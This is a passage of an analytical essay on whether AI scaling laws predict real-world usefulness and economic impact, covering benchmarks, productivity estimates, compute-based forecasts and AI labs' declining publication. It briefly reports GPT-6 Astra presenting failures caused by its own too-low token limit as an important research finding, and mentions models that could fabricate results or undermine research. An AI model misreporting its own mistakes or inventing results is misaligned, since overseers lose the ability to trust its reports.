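The 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, shows how much the second kind of help can matter. A version of o1 wrote thousands of candidate programs for each problem. Under the normal limit of 50 submissions per problem, OpenAI's selection method earned 213 points, compared with an expected 156 for choosing at random. With 10,000 submissions allowed, the system earned 362, just above the threshold for a gold medal. The extra points came from using the official grader to find the good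 programs, and no such grader exists for tasks like choosing among drafts of a business plan.

When no program can grade the work, developers can train against a reward model, but OpenAI found in earlier experiments that too much of this training makes the true result worse. Even on questions with clear answers, longer reasoning sometimes lowers accuracy. There is no good reason to assume that improvement in strategy or management would follow the same curve as improvement in contest mathematics.

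*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other work. The Berkeley team trained two open models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Gemma family, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model got better and the other got worse. Adding programming problems to the Qwen model's training improved its programming but did not help on every task. The team concluded that success in the training subject does not reliably predict results in others.

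These were fairly small models trained briefly on one or two subjects, whereas large developers train on a much wider range. OpenAI's own results are more encouraging. After much more training, o3 scored 22.8 points higher than o1 on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software problems. But automated tests grade that work too, so the result shows transfer from contest programming to practical programming and doesn't test whether the gains extend to work that isn't graded automatically.

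*EdgeBench* goes further with 19 tasks from finance, education, healthcare and law, many of them graded against a written list of criteria. Average scores on these tasks also followed an S-shaped curve. However, the agents could submit a draft, receive comments based on the grading criteria and try again. In a physics task that the researchers describe in detail, an agent submitted 224 times, more often than most clients would review a report. Only 27 of those submissions raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point.

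OpenAI's o1 announcement includes a small test that relied on people's preferences instead of an answer key. For a set of difficult open-ended requests, people compared anonymous replies from GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early version of o1. They strongly preferred o1-preview for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some tasks that mainly involved writing or language. Because the test compared two finished products, it shows where people preferred the new model but not how preferences change as compute grows. A scaling study could measure that change by using the same kind of judging on models that differ only in how much reinforcement learning they received.

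## Studies of real work and the economy

OpenAI and Anthropic have both studied the tasks that professionals do, and Anthropic has estimated what its models could add to national productivity. These studies come closest to testing the third and fourth links, from benchmarks to real work and from real work to economy-wide change. Neither company varied training compute or loss, so the studies can show how useful a model is, or how much later models have improved, but not how much of the improvement came from scale.

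### Professional tasks, judged blind

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) assembled 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they considered occupations where at least 60% of the work is digital and picked those with the highest total wages. People in the chosen occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. An expert needs seven hours on average to complete a task.

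For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared the models' work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models, and the graders rated its work as good as the expert's or better 47.6% of the time. But the graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, and they could sometimes guess the source of the work because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

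GDPval's tasks are built from real work and are much closer to a job than exam questions are. Unlike in most jobs, though, the prompt supplies all the context and the model can't ask anyone a question. When the team supplied less context, the models did worse. The team also left out work that depends on tacit knowledge, proprietary software or talking to other people. A good score on GDPval therefore doesn't establish that an employer would save time.

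The team estimated possible savings for an expert who tries the model first and does the task alone if the result is unsatisfactory. Suppose a task takes seven hours, checking the model's attempt takes one, and 40% of attempts are good enough. The expert then spends an average of 1 + 0.6 × 7 = 5.2 hours, saving about a quarter of the time. If checking takes three hours, the average rises to 7.2 hours, which is longer than doing the task without the model.

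OpenAI's models improved roughly linearly on GDPval, but this trend is measured over time rather than against training compute, and the models differ in much more than compute. For example, o3 and GPT-5 had extensive training in reasoning that GPT-4o lacked. The study did vary test-time compute, by running o3 and GPT-5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort. More effort gave better results, which is evidence that this kind of compute helps with professional tasks. A set of changes that included prompting GPT-5 to check its work and formatting also raised its win rate by about 5 points without further training.

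OpenAI could test the effect of training compute by repeating the blind comparison with models that differ only in size, as it did with news articles written by the GPT-3 models.

In 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, at about 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, November 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a new set of 206 tasks but found it poor at software engineering. Kan and colleagues consider it a mistake to choose fields by share of GDP, as GDPval does, because AI's impact is so uneven. Their test concentrates on fields such as chip design and cybersecurity and leaves out government and real estate. That selection is suitable for tracking the strongest models, but GDPval's broader one is more useful for judging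 claims about the whole economy.

### Time saved in conversations with Claude

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) uses 100,000 conversations with Claude. Claude read each transcript and estimated how long the task would have taken a competent professional without AI and how long it took the user with AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about an hour and a half without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%.

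To estimate the effect on national productivity, Anthropic took the logarithm of each task's speedup and weighted it by the task's share of working time and the occupation's share of national wages. It assumed no gain for tasks missing from the sample. An 80% time saving makes a worker five times as fast, and the natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61. If such tasks made up 11% of the national wage bill, productivity would rise by 0.11 × 1.61, or about 0.18 in log terms. Spread over ten years, that is 1.8% a year, which matches Anthropic's headline figure for the United States and would roughly double the recent growth rate.

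The result depends heavily on the time estimates. If the true saving were 40%, the logarithm would be 0.51 and the annual gain less than 0.6%. Anthropic notes that randomized trials have typically found smaller savings than it estimated, including 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in some cases a loss of time. One likely reason is that Claude has no record of what happens after a conversation ends, when the user may spend an hour checking and correcting the answer.

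Anthropic checked Claude's time estimates against recorded times for 1,000 software tasks. Claude ranked the tasks by length almost as well as the developers did, with a correlation of 0.44 compared with their 0.50. On the logarithms of the times, which also reflect how much the tasks differ in length, the correlations were 0.46 for Claude and 0.67 for the developers. Anthropic describes Claude as only slightly worse, which fits the first comparison much better than the second. The check did not test how well Claude estimates the time people spend working with AI.

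Anthropic also assumed that the whole economy would adopt AI within ten years and that the models would not improve in that time. It says that the figure is not a prediction and that better models could make the gain much larger. It later lowered the estimate to account for tasks that Claude fails. The Decoder describes the new estimate as roughly half the old one. A summary of the later report, *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026), gives 1.2 percentage points a year based on Claude's consumer service, a cut of a third, and 1.0 based on use by other companies' software, a cut of a little under half.

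Neither version relates the savings to training compute, loss or benchmark scores. Anthropic plans to repeat the analysis as its models improve, but a trend over time would also reflect changes in how people use them. For example, the share of people working with Claude rather than handing it whole tasks rose in late 2025, and Anthropic suggested that new features such as file creation and memory might be the reason.

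Even the original 1.8% would return the United States to the growth rates of the 1960s and late 1990s. Anthropic distinguishes bounded gains like this from the structural changes that followed electrification, when firms reorganized production instead of only doing old tasks faster.

### Tests of AI research ability

AI research is a special case because a model that speeds it up could help later models arrive sooner. Developers test for this ability and report the results in their system cards. In 2025, Anthropic's cards included tasks such as speeding up the training of a small language model, and the company asked its staff whether a model could do a junior researcher's job. OpenAI tested whether models could reproduce published AI research and make code changes that its engineers had made.

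A company can use these tests to detect when a model is becoming able to do research. The tests don't measure the speed of research, which would require comparing how much a team achieves with and without the model. They also compare one product with the next, so they have the same problem as GDPval.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it was finally the automated AI research intern he had wanted, according to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers. His opinion is some evidence that the model is useful, but it doesn't measure how much faster the work now goes.

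### Forecasts from brains

The explicit attempts to calculate how much compute transformative AI would need came from outside the companies. The best known is the 2020 framework that Hilton and colleagues discussed, from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report at Open Philanthropy. She estimated the training compute from six comparisons with biology, including the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up and all the computation animal brains performed over the course of evolution. She then asked when such a training run would become affordable, given falling hardware prices, better algorithms and developers' willingness to spend.

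The choice of comparison matters a great deal. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second would perform about 10^24 in thirty years. Meta used almost 40 times that to train Llama 3, which did not transform the economy. The evolutionary estimate is many orders of magnitude higher. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) object that Cotra's combined distribution covers more than 20 orders of magnitude. They also object that models like hers are hard to check against progress so far because they forecast only human-level AI and no earlier milestones.

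### How much text gives a model away

Barnett and Besiroglu, at Epoch AI, proposed starting from loss instead. Their method, the Direct Approach, assumes that a model must be competent if nobody can tell its work from an expert's. Cotra had considered extrapolating performance directly but set the idea aside because it was unclear what to measure. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed measuring how much text a judge has to read before telling the model's writing from a human's.

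Imagine an ideal judge who knows the true probability p of each token in human writing and the probability q that the model gives it. Each token is evidence about who wrote the text, and its strength is log(p/q). The model's loss is the average of −log q over human text, and the floor is the average of −log p, so

loss − floor = average of log(p/q)

In other words, the excess of loss over its floor is the average evidence per token. A judge who starts with even odds and wants to reach a given level of confidence needs roughly

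tokens = log(odds) / (loss − floor)

If the excess is 0.25 nats and the judge wants odds of 10 to 1, the judge needs about 9 tokens, since the natural logarithm of 10 is 2.30 and 2.30 / 0.25 is about 9. Barnett and Besiroglu's full formula allows for judges who sometimes stop at the wrong answer, which lowers the average to between 7 and 8. DeepMind's published formula gives Chinchilla the same excess of 0.25 nats, so an ideal judge would recognize its text as machine-written within a sentence. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* also notes that halving the excess doubles the text required.

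People are much worse judges than the ideal judge, so Barnett and Besiroglu add a slowdown factor, which is how many times more text a human expert needs to detect a model. Epoch AI polled its own staff, whose median estimate was 53. It also used the length of a scientific paper, about 5,600 tokens, as a guide to how long a model must go undetected, reasoning that AI able to produce research indistinguishable from real research would probably be transformative.

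With a slowdown of 50, a judge would need about 460 tokens to identify Chinchilla. For a model to go unidentified for a whole paper, the excess would have to fall to 2.30 × 50 / 5,600, or about 0.021 nats. Chinchilla's published constants imply that this would take about 9 million times the compute used to train Chinchilla. The constants from Epoch AI's 2024 correction, which Besiroglu also worked on, imply about 90,000 times.

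Epoch AI's model combined a range of possible compute requirements for transformative AI with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms. With default settings, the model gave a 57% chance that enough compute would be available by 2030 and an 85% chance by 2050. Epoch AI stressed that these figures were extrapolations and did not represent its researchers' overall views.

### Objections to the Direct Approach

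Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, called the approach elegant and recommended publishing it, but disliked several of its assumptions, including that evidence builds up gradually. A model might write almost perfectly but occasionally make a mistake that no person would make, as image generators did with hands. Suppose the model's excess loss is 0.02 nats per token, all of it from one such mistake, worth 20 nats, in every 1,000 tokens. By the formula, a judge would need about 115 tokens to identify the model, but would typically have to wait about 1,000 for the mistake to appear. The model would pass as human for longer than predicted and could still ruin every long document it wrote.

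Sempere also doubted the slowdown factor, since judges who knew they were updating too slowly could update faster. He thought people were more likely to misread some of the evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu had proposed an experiment that could help settle this. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure who had written it, and researchers would compare their speed with the ideal judge's. Until someone runs such an experiment, the forecast relies on a staff poll for the slowdown factor, one of its central numbers.

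The scaling law itself is another weak point. Sempere noted that its formula has enough adjustable constants to fit many shapes, although he was more worried about whether the trend would continue. The method is also sensitive to errors in the floor, because it depends on the small difference between a model's loss and that floor. Epoch AI's correction raised the floor and cut Chinchilla's excess loss from 0.25 to 0.16 nats. The fitted floor might also be the limit of only one network design and training method. If so, a judge could still tell a model's text from human writing after its loss had reached the floor.

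DeepMind fitted its scaling law to general internet text, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and a model with a lower loss on such text is not necessarily better at science. Barnett and Besiroglu accept that the law applies only to the models and data used to fit it, and they suggest fitting new laws to economically valuable tasks.

A machine can be extremely useful without resembling a person. For example, a program can play Go very well in a style no human would use. Barnett and Besiroglu accept this, so they present their result as an upper bound on the compute required. Epoch AI adjusted its forecast accordingly, reducing the distance from 10^25 operations to five-sevenths of its original size on a logarithmic scale, so that a requirement of 10^32 becomes 10^30. The size of that adjustment is also a matter of judgment.

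Whether imitating papers amounts to doing research is harder to settle, because a model that only writes could invent the experimental results it reports. Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge unlimited time and any tools, so a sufficiently thorough judge would catch the fabrication. But the loss formula describes a judge who reads text token by token, which is very different from one who repeats the experiments.

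Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledged that their method, the Direct Approach, had not been tested empirically. They suggested trying it on tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, where researchers know how much compute success took. Their account improves on the companies' general statements because they name the loss they consider sufficient and explain why. But their argument for transformative AI assumes that research indistinguishable from a scientist's would change the economy, so it provides no evidence about the fourth link.

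### Evidence from late 2026

Epoch AI has since tested the current models on its own staff's work, grading them against the standards it applies to employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The October test covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. If a human employee had submitted any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

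The models did better at clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than at work that called for judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A research intern might make the same mistake, which a supervisor would need to catch.

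Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard. This bears directly on the third link, because Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks but still did not produce work that Epoch AI would accept without revision. The evidence is narrow because it comes from a few tasks at one organization. The October test also left out making simple charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt.

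Hong and colleagues think this all-or-nothing standard may help explain why AI's economic impact lags behind its benchmark scores. A model could go from meeting 65% of the criteria to meeting 95% while a person still had to check and repair everything it produced. Once it met all the criteria for a task, as with the charts, the employer could hand that task over to the model. How much a small improvement is worth would therefore depend on how close the model already was to an acceptable result. Exact-match scoring has a similar effect, making steady progress show up as a jump.

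AI's effect on overall productivity growth appears small so far in national statistics, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026). They think the recent pickup in US productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Most firms still use AI little or not at all.

The money spent on computing has been easier to detect. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026), a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate the data center boom's effect on the US economy. He found that spending had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment. The boom had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the accompanying rise in share prices. Both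 figures measure extra demand. Furman believes AI has also begun to raise productivity slightly, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large" and left them out of the calculation.

In July, Furman had told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019 (Feng, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, "Has AI really raised productivity?"). He expected annual productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, and dismissed the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. That one-point increase is close to Anthropic's revised estimate, though Furman was making a forecast and Anthropic was calculating what its existing models could do.

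Furman estimated that perhaps 10% of firms had learned to use AI well and become much more productive. Most had hardly started, and some had become temporarily less productive because they were paying people to experiment with it. He was optimistic partly because firms were using only a small part of what existing models can do. If he is right, productivity could rise for years without any further fall in loss, and economists would have to separate that delayed gain from the effect of better models.

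## The publication record after 2023

OpenAI and DeepMind published their best-known studies of loss between 2020 and 2022. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size, training data or compute. Developers have kept publishing research since then, some of it on scaling, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic now publish much less about how loss falls during pretraining. The link from compute to loss is especially hard for outsiders to check, because usually only the developer knows what loss it predicted for a model.

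### Scaling studies by developer

| Developer | Before March 2023 | March 2023 and later |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Loss curves for text, images and mathematics (2020); benchmarks across eight model sizes (2020); reward models (2022); reinforcement learning in games (early 2023) | GPT-4 forecasts without the fitted constants (2023); reasoning charts without compute figures (2024); professional tasks done by finished models (2025) |
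| Google and DeepMind | Benchmarks across six model sizes (2021); fine-tuning and image recognition (2021); equal-compute training runs (2022); emergent abilities and inverse scaling (2022) | Best model size for a given budget (2023); reinforcement learning in games (2026) |
| Anthropic | Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities (2022); agreement with users' opinions (2022) | Longer reasoning that lowers accuracy (2025); time saved by users (2025) |
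| Meta | – | Loss and benchmark forecasts for Llama 3 (2024); reinforcement-learning curves (2025); methods for small-scale experiments (2026) |
| Apple | – | Benchmark scores predicted from compute (2025) |
| DeepSeek | – | Best model size for a given budget (2024) |
| ByteDance | – | Agents working for twelve hours (2026) |

A company marked with a dash in the table may still have published scaling-law research. Meta researchers, for example, had published scaling laws for models that combine text with images and speech by January 2023. DeepSeek has no earlier papers because it did not exist until that year. The table also leaves out many smaller papers, especially from Google.

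Google's May 2023 report on its PaLM 2 language model came partway through this change. Anil and colleagues described how the best model size grows with compute but withheld the size of PaLM 2, so readers could not see how Google had applied the rule.

Anthropic's published work moved further from pretraining. In 2022, its researchers, led by Danny Hernandez, measured how repeated passages in the training text raise a model's loss. Its later studies in the table measure reasoning time and the use of its products. OpenAI still uses pretraining as a variable in some safety research, such as its November 2026 study of how well models reason without writing anything down.

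DeepSeek disclosed more than any of these companies. In January 2024, Bi and colleagues published formulas for the best batch size, learning rate and model size. For each tenfold increase in compute, the best batch size roughly doubles and the best learning rate falls by about a quarter. OpenAI's 2020 team had not tuned these two settings for its small models, which was one reason its advice was wrong. Readers can check how DeepSeek dealt with the same problem. DeepSeek also used small runs to predict the performance of models trained with up to a thousand times as much compute.

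Apple released the results of all 130 of its training runs. Meta published fitted curves for reinforcement learning in 2025, but it launched Llama 4 that year with a blog post instead of a technical report like the one for Llama 3. ByteDance's study of agents reports their scores over time but gives no information about how to train a model.

### Counts of papers

In a preprint posted on July 16, 2026, John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how science works, and his colleagues counted the publications of AI companies. Xu (2026) describes the method in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI startups have never published a research paper"). The team took all 317 private AI companies worth more than $1 billion at some time between 1998 and 2025. It searched for their journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints, and kept those with a company researcher as first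 or corresponding author.

This search found 2,077 publications: 1,389 peer-reviewed papers and 688 preprints. More than half of the companies had no publications. The top 5% of companies, about 16, received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, but only eight had published five or more qualifying papers. The companies together produced one in a thousand of all AI papers published in 2025, according to Roughly Daily, a blog that reposted *Science* magazine's account of the preprint.

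Ioannidis calls the lack of documentation a "very weird paradox" for a field that is supposedly reshaping science. But the count leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where OpenAI and Anthropic now release much of their work. It also covers only private companies, which excludes Google, Meta and Apple. Most of the 317 firms don't train large general-purpose models, so their publication records have little to do with scaling laws.

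The totals also show no decline after 2023. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) looked at the preceding decade and found that publication was already very uneven. Google's researchers had written nearly one in seven of the industry's AI papers, while among 160 less productive companies the median was two papers and the average nine. A typical AI company had never published much, and the change that matters for scaling laws took place at a few firms that used to publish a lot.

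A company can also publish many papers that reveal little about its best models. Daniel Zhang, a policy manager at Stanford who helped establish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, described this pattern to Albergotti (2024) in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*. The index scores developers on what they disclose. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reported that the industry was withholding key information. The index's average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though its criteria and the list of companies also changed. Among the subjects companies disclosed least about were training data and training compute, which are both needed to fit a scaling law.

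### Policies and stated reasons

In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI gave both competition and safety as its reasons for withholding details. It also planned to share further details with outsiders who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that month that competition was the more important reason for the time being and that safety would become more important later. OpenAI's 2018 charter had already predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing.

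Google changed its publication policy at about the same time. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, had told staff at a February meeting that the company would share papers only after turning the work into products. ChatGPT, released less than three months before that meeting, used the Transformer design that Google researchers had published in 2017.

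The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules for publishing research, based on interviews with seven current and former researchers. The laboratory held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper should be published. A person close to the company replied that the rules kept researchers from spending time on papers that would never be approved, and that DeepMind still published hundreds of papers a year. A six-month delay would make little difference to checking a scaling law, which stays useful for years. The approval process could matter much more, because a paper that fails it may never appear.

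Anthropic said in its 2023 statement on AI safety that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up capabilities progress. A year later, Albergotti attributed the same practice to "competitive purposes", but he was paraphrasing the company, so the words may not be Anthropic's own. He also reported that Anthropic was still committed to publishing all its safety research.

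According to Albergotti, leading AI firms were asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers. When he asked the chief executive of one major company, whom he didn't name, about plans to publish its discoveries, the executive "looked at me like I was crazy". Albergotti considered Meta the only exception among the large American developers.

### OpenAI's economists

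In December 2025, Wired reported, citing four people, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish findings about the harm AI might do to the economy, the subject of the fourth link. At least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left in the preceding months, partly for this reason.

The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, then wrote to staff that the company had to build solutions as well as raise hard problems, because it was putting the technology into the world. OpenAI said it had broadened its economic research since hiring its first chief economist in 2024.

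Kwon's memo did not tell staff to avoid difficult subjects, and Wired did not publish any withheld study. OpenAI also released GDPval in the month Cunningham left, even though a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored higher than all of OpenAI's own. The company was willing to publish at least some unflattering comparisons. But GDPval measures what models can do, while the dispute was about what AI might do to workers and the economy, and a company could easily be more open about its models' abilities than about their economic effects.

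### Control over outside evaluators

Outside evaluators could fill some of the gaps in the published record if developers gave them access and let them report what they found. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over such reports. Reuters cited two unnamed people who knew about the talks.

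A month earlier, Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without the company editing them, and OpenAI had made a similar promise. But the two sources told Reuters that both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5. They were especially worried about evaluators who work inside the laboratories and could take secrets to a rival. The proposals included having company staff watch evaluators and banning anyone from evaluating two laboratories at once. One source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by October 8.

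Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not fit all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could disclose that it had made large cuts. Reuters also saw a contract stating that the laboratories already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the laboratories' consent.

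These talks were about evaluating models for risks, and Stan does not mention loss curves. But OpenAI plans to let outside groups test its models during training. An evaluator with that access could record the company's loss forecast early in a run and later compare it with the result. This would answer the question that GPT-4.5 left open, though the public would learn the answer only if the contract allowed the evaluator to publish it.

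### Which explanations have evidence

Trade secrecy has the best direct evidence. OpenAI cited competition in the GPT-4 report as a reason for withholding details, Sutskever ranked it above safety as a reason, and Dean linked publication to products. Researchers outside the companies find the motive easy to understand. In Xu's article, Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas says that a drug company can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, whereas an AI company usually gains little by disclosing a technique. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta gives the Transformer as a cautionary example, because Google patented parts of the design but nobody pays Google for it.

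The companies that kept publishing also fit this explanation. Meta and DeepSeek gave away the models described in their scaling studies, so they had less to protect, and Apple earns most of its money from devices. This evidence is circumstantial, because none of these companies has said it published for that reason.

Keeping methods secret also protects a company only partly, because a competitor can query its model a huge number of times and train another model on the answers without knowing how the original was trained. This is called distillation. Anthropic told investors that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were violating its policies or terms. Some experts believe that much of this use was distillation, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026).

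Anthropic's 2023 statement is direct evidence for a different motive, the fear of speeding up the whole field. But a company worried about safety would withhold many of the same results as a company worried about its profits. The two should differ over information that no longer helps anyone build a better model. For example, a competitor would gain very little today from the constants of GPT-4's loss curve, but researchers could still use them to check OpenAI's forecast. A developer that withheld results only to avoid speeding up progress would have little reason to keep such old figures secret, while a developer protecting its profits might do so if it still used the same methods.

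Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that either publishing AI research freely or keeping it secret is clearly safer. She thinks that whichever companies choose, the research could speed up the development of models that cause serious social and safety problems.

The move to reinforcement learning partly explains the change in subject. Once training in reasoning became a major source of progress, researchers had good reason to study it, and Meta and Google DeepMind did. But OpenAI withheld GPT-4's details eighteen months before it announced o1, so the move cannot have been the reason. It also doesn't explain why the o1 charts lack compute figures, since Meta's researchers studied the same kind of training and published their formula, their compute and an estimate of the error.

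Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, which hosts openly released models, suggests that startups publish blog posts and technical reports because they work too fast for academic journals, where peer review can take months or years. Many publications fit this pattern, including OpenAI's announcements of o1 and GPT-4.5 and Anthropic's study of productivity. But the format does not determine how much a company discloses. OpenAI's January 2020 study was a preprint and gave every fitted constant, and a blog post can include numbers on a chart's axes. Ghosh also considers the choice of journal or blog less important than whether a company releases enough code, data or models for others to verify its results.

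There is some evidence that companies suppress unwelcome results, but it is limited. It includes the accounts of OpenAI's economists and a Financial Times report that quoted a DeepMind researcher. The researcher said DeepMind had stopped a paper showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than rivals, especially GPT-4. The same person said DeepMind had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it might have seemed hostile.

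Neither newspaper's sources described a failed scaling law. Developers have also published results that count against the view that more scale always helps, such as Anthropic's study of longer reasoning. The missing curves don't show that loss stopped falling as predicted or that every unpublished forecast came true.

### What missing details cost

Even a published scaling law can be impossible to check. In a 2025 study, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer surveyed 51 papers on scaling. They found that 45 used a power law to describe their results, and that most left out details needed to reproduce the fit. The survey included academic work, so trade secrecy cannot explain all the omissions. The study proposed a checklist for future papers.

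Details that look minor, such as how a model splits text into tokens, can change which model appears better. Suppose one developer reports a loss of 2.0 nats per token and another reports 2.3. If the first model's tokens average four characters and the second's average five, the losses are 0.50 and 0.46 nats per character, so the second model predicts the text better despite its higher published loss. A reader can't tell which model is better without knowing both the average token lengths and the test text.

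Outsiders could correct the early scaling laws only because OpenAI and DeepMind had published details of this kind. A similar mistake in an unpublished formula could last until the company itself noticed it. But developers have a strong incentive to check their formulas, because planning a large run badly loses them a great deal of money.

Selective publication causes a separate problem. Imagine a forecasting method that is accurate only 30% of the time. If a company uses it to make ten independent forecasts, the chance that at least one will be accurate is

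1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97

The company could then publish an accurate forecast 97% of the time, even though the method usually fails. A reader who sees one success needs to know how many other forecasts the company made.

Josh Albrecht, the technology chief of the startup Imbue, told Albergotti that AI developers' lack of openness had "put a damper on academic investigations". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned in the same article that without large-scale public computing, a very narrow set of actors would hold insights that are hard to publish. More computing for universities would let academics repeat experiments like DeepMind's at a moderate scale, but they still could not check a developer's forecast for its largest model without the developer's numbers.

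### Anthropic's prospectus

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, which an American company must file before it first sells shares to the public. The prospectus has to describe the business and its risks to prospective investors, so readers might expect it to include information that the company's research leaves out.

Anthropic's IPO filing appears to add little about scaling laws themselves. None of the ten main points that Mowshowitz draws from it concerns a loss curve, a fitted formula or a forecast of what a larger model will be able to do. This omission is weak evidence about what Anthropic knows. American securities law partly protects companies from lawsuits over forecasts that turn out to be wrong, but not in an initial public offering. A company going public therefore has a legal reason to leave out such forecasts, even if it is confident in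 them.

The filing shows how much money depends on continued progress and demand. Fried puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $637 billion, while Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion. Part of the difference may come from a contract with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, which either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Anthropic's computing contracts run for years and include minimum payments even for unused capacity, but many of its customers pay only for what they use and have made no long-term commitment. If better models failed to bring in more work, Anthropic would still owe the minimum payments.

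Investors also learned that nearly 2,000 customers were spending at least $1 million a year with Anthropic, and that 250 of them were spending at least $10 million. These figures are useful evidence about the third link, because companies rarely pay that much year after year for a tool that does no useful work. They do not measure what the work was worth or how much training compute contributed to it.

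By the same figures, Anthropic is far from changing the whole economy. Half of the 500 largest American companies pay it $100,000 a year, but in the third quarter of 2026 its products made up less than 0.1% of these customers' total expenses. The economic effect could be larger than that percentage suggests, since a small expense can support a large gain, as electricity does in many offices. But that effect would have to come from what customers do with the models.

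Anthropic is nevertheless betting that AI will transform the economy more profoundly than industrialization, electricity and the internet, according to a Reuters report on an earlier copy of its prospectus. That is a larger change than the usual definition of transformative AI requires. Gruber (2026), who quotes the report in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, is scathing about the bet and argues that Anthropic's revenue was growing because it sold computing at a loss. In 2025 the company lost more than $8 billion from operations on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. Mowshowitz replies with more recent figures showing a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Neither argument tests whether models will become good enough to justify Anthropic's claim.

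The plan for reaching that point depends on more than extending a pretraining curve. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems would help build better AI systems, which would speed up the next round. He says Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Anthropic states in its risk factors, quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research.

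A pretraining law does not predict how quickly a model will find better methods. To test the loop, Anthropic would have to measure whether each new model speeds up its researchers by more than the last one did. The company also warns that misaligned models could undermine the research they perform, and that it may become less able to measure their alignment. If that happened, faster research might not bring reliable progress.
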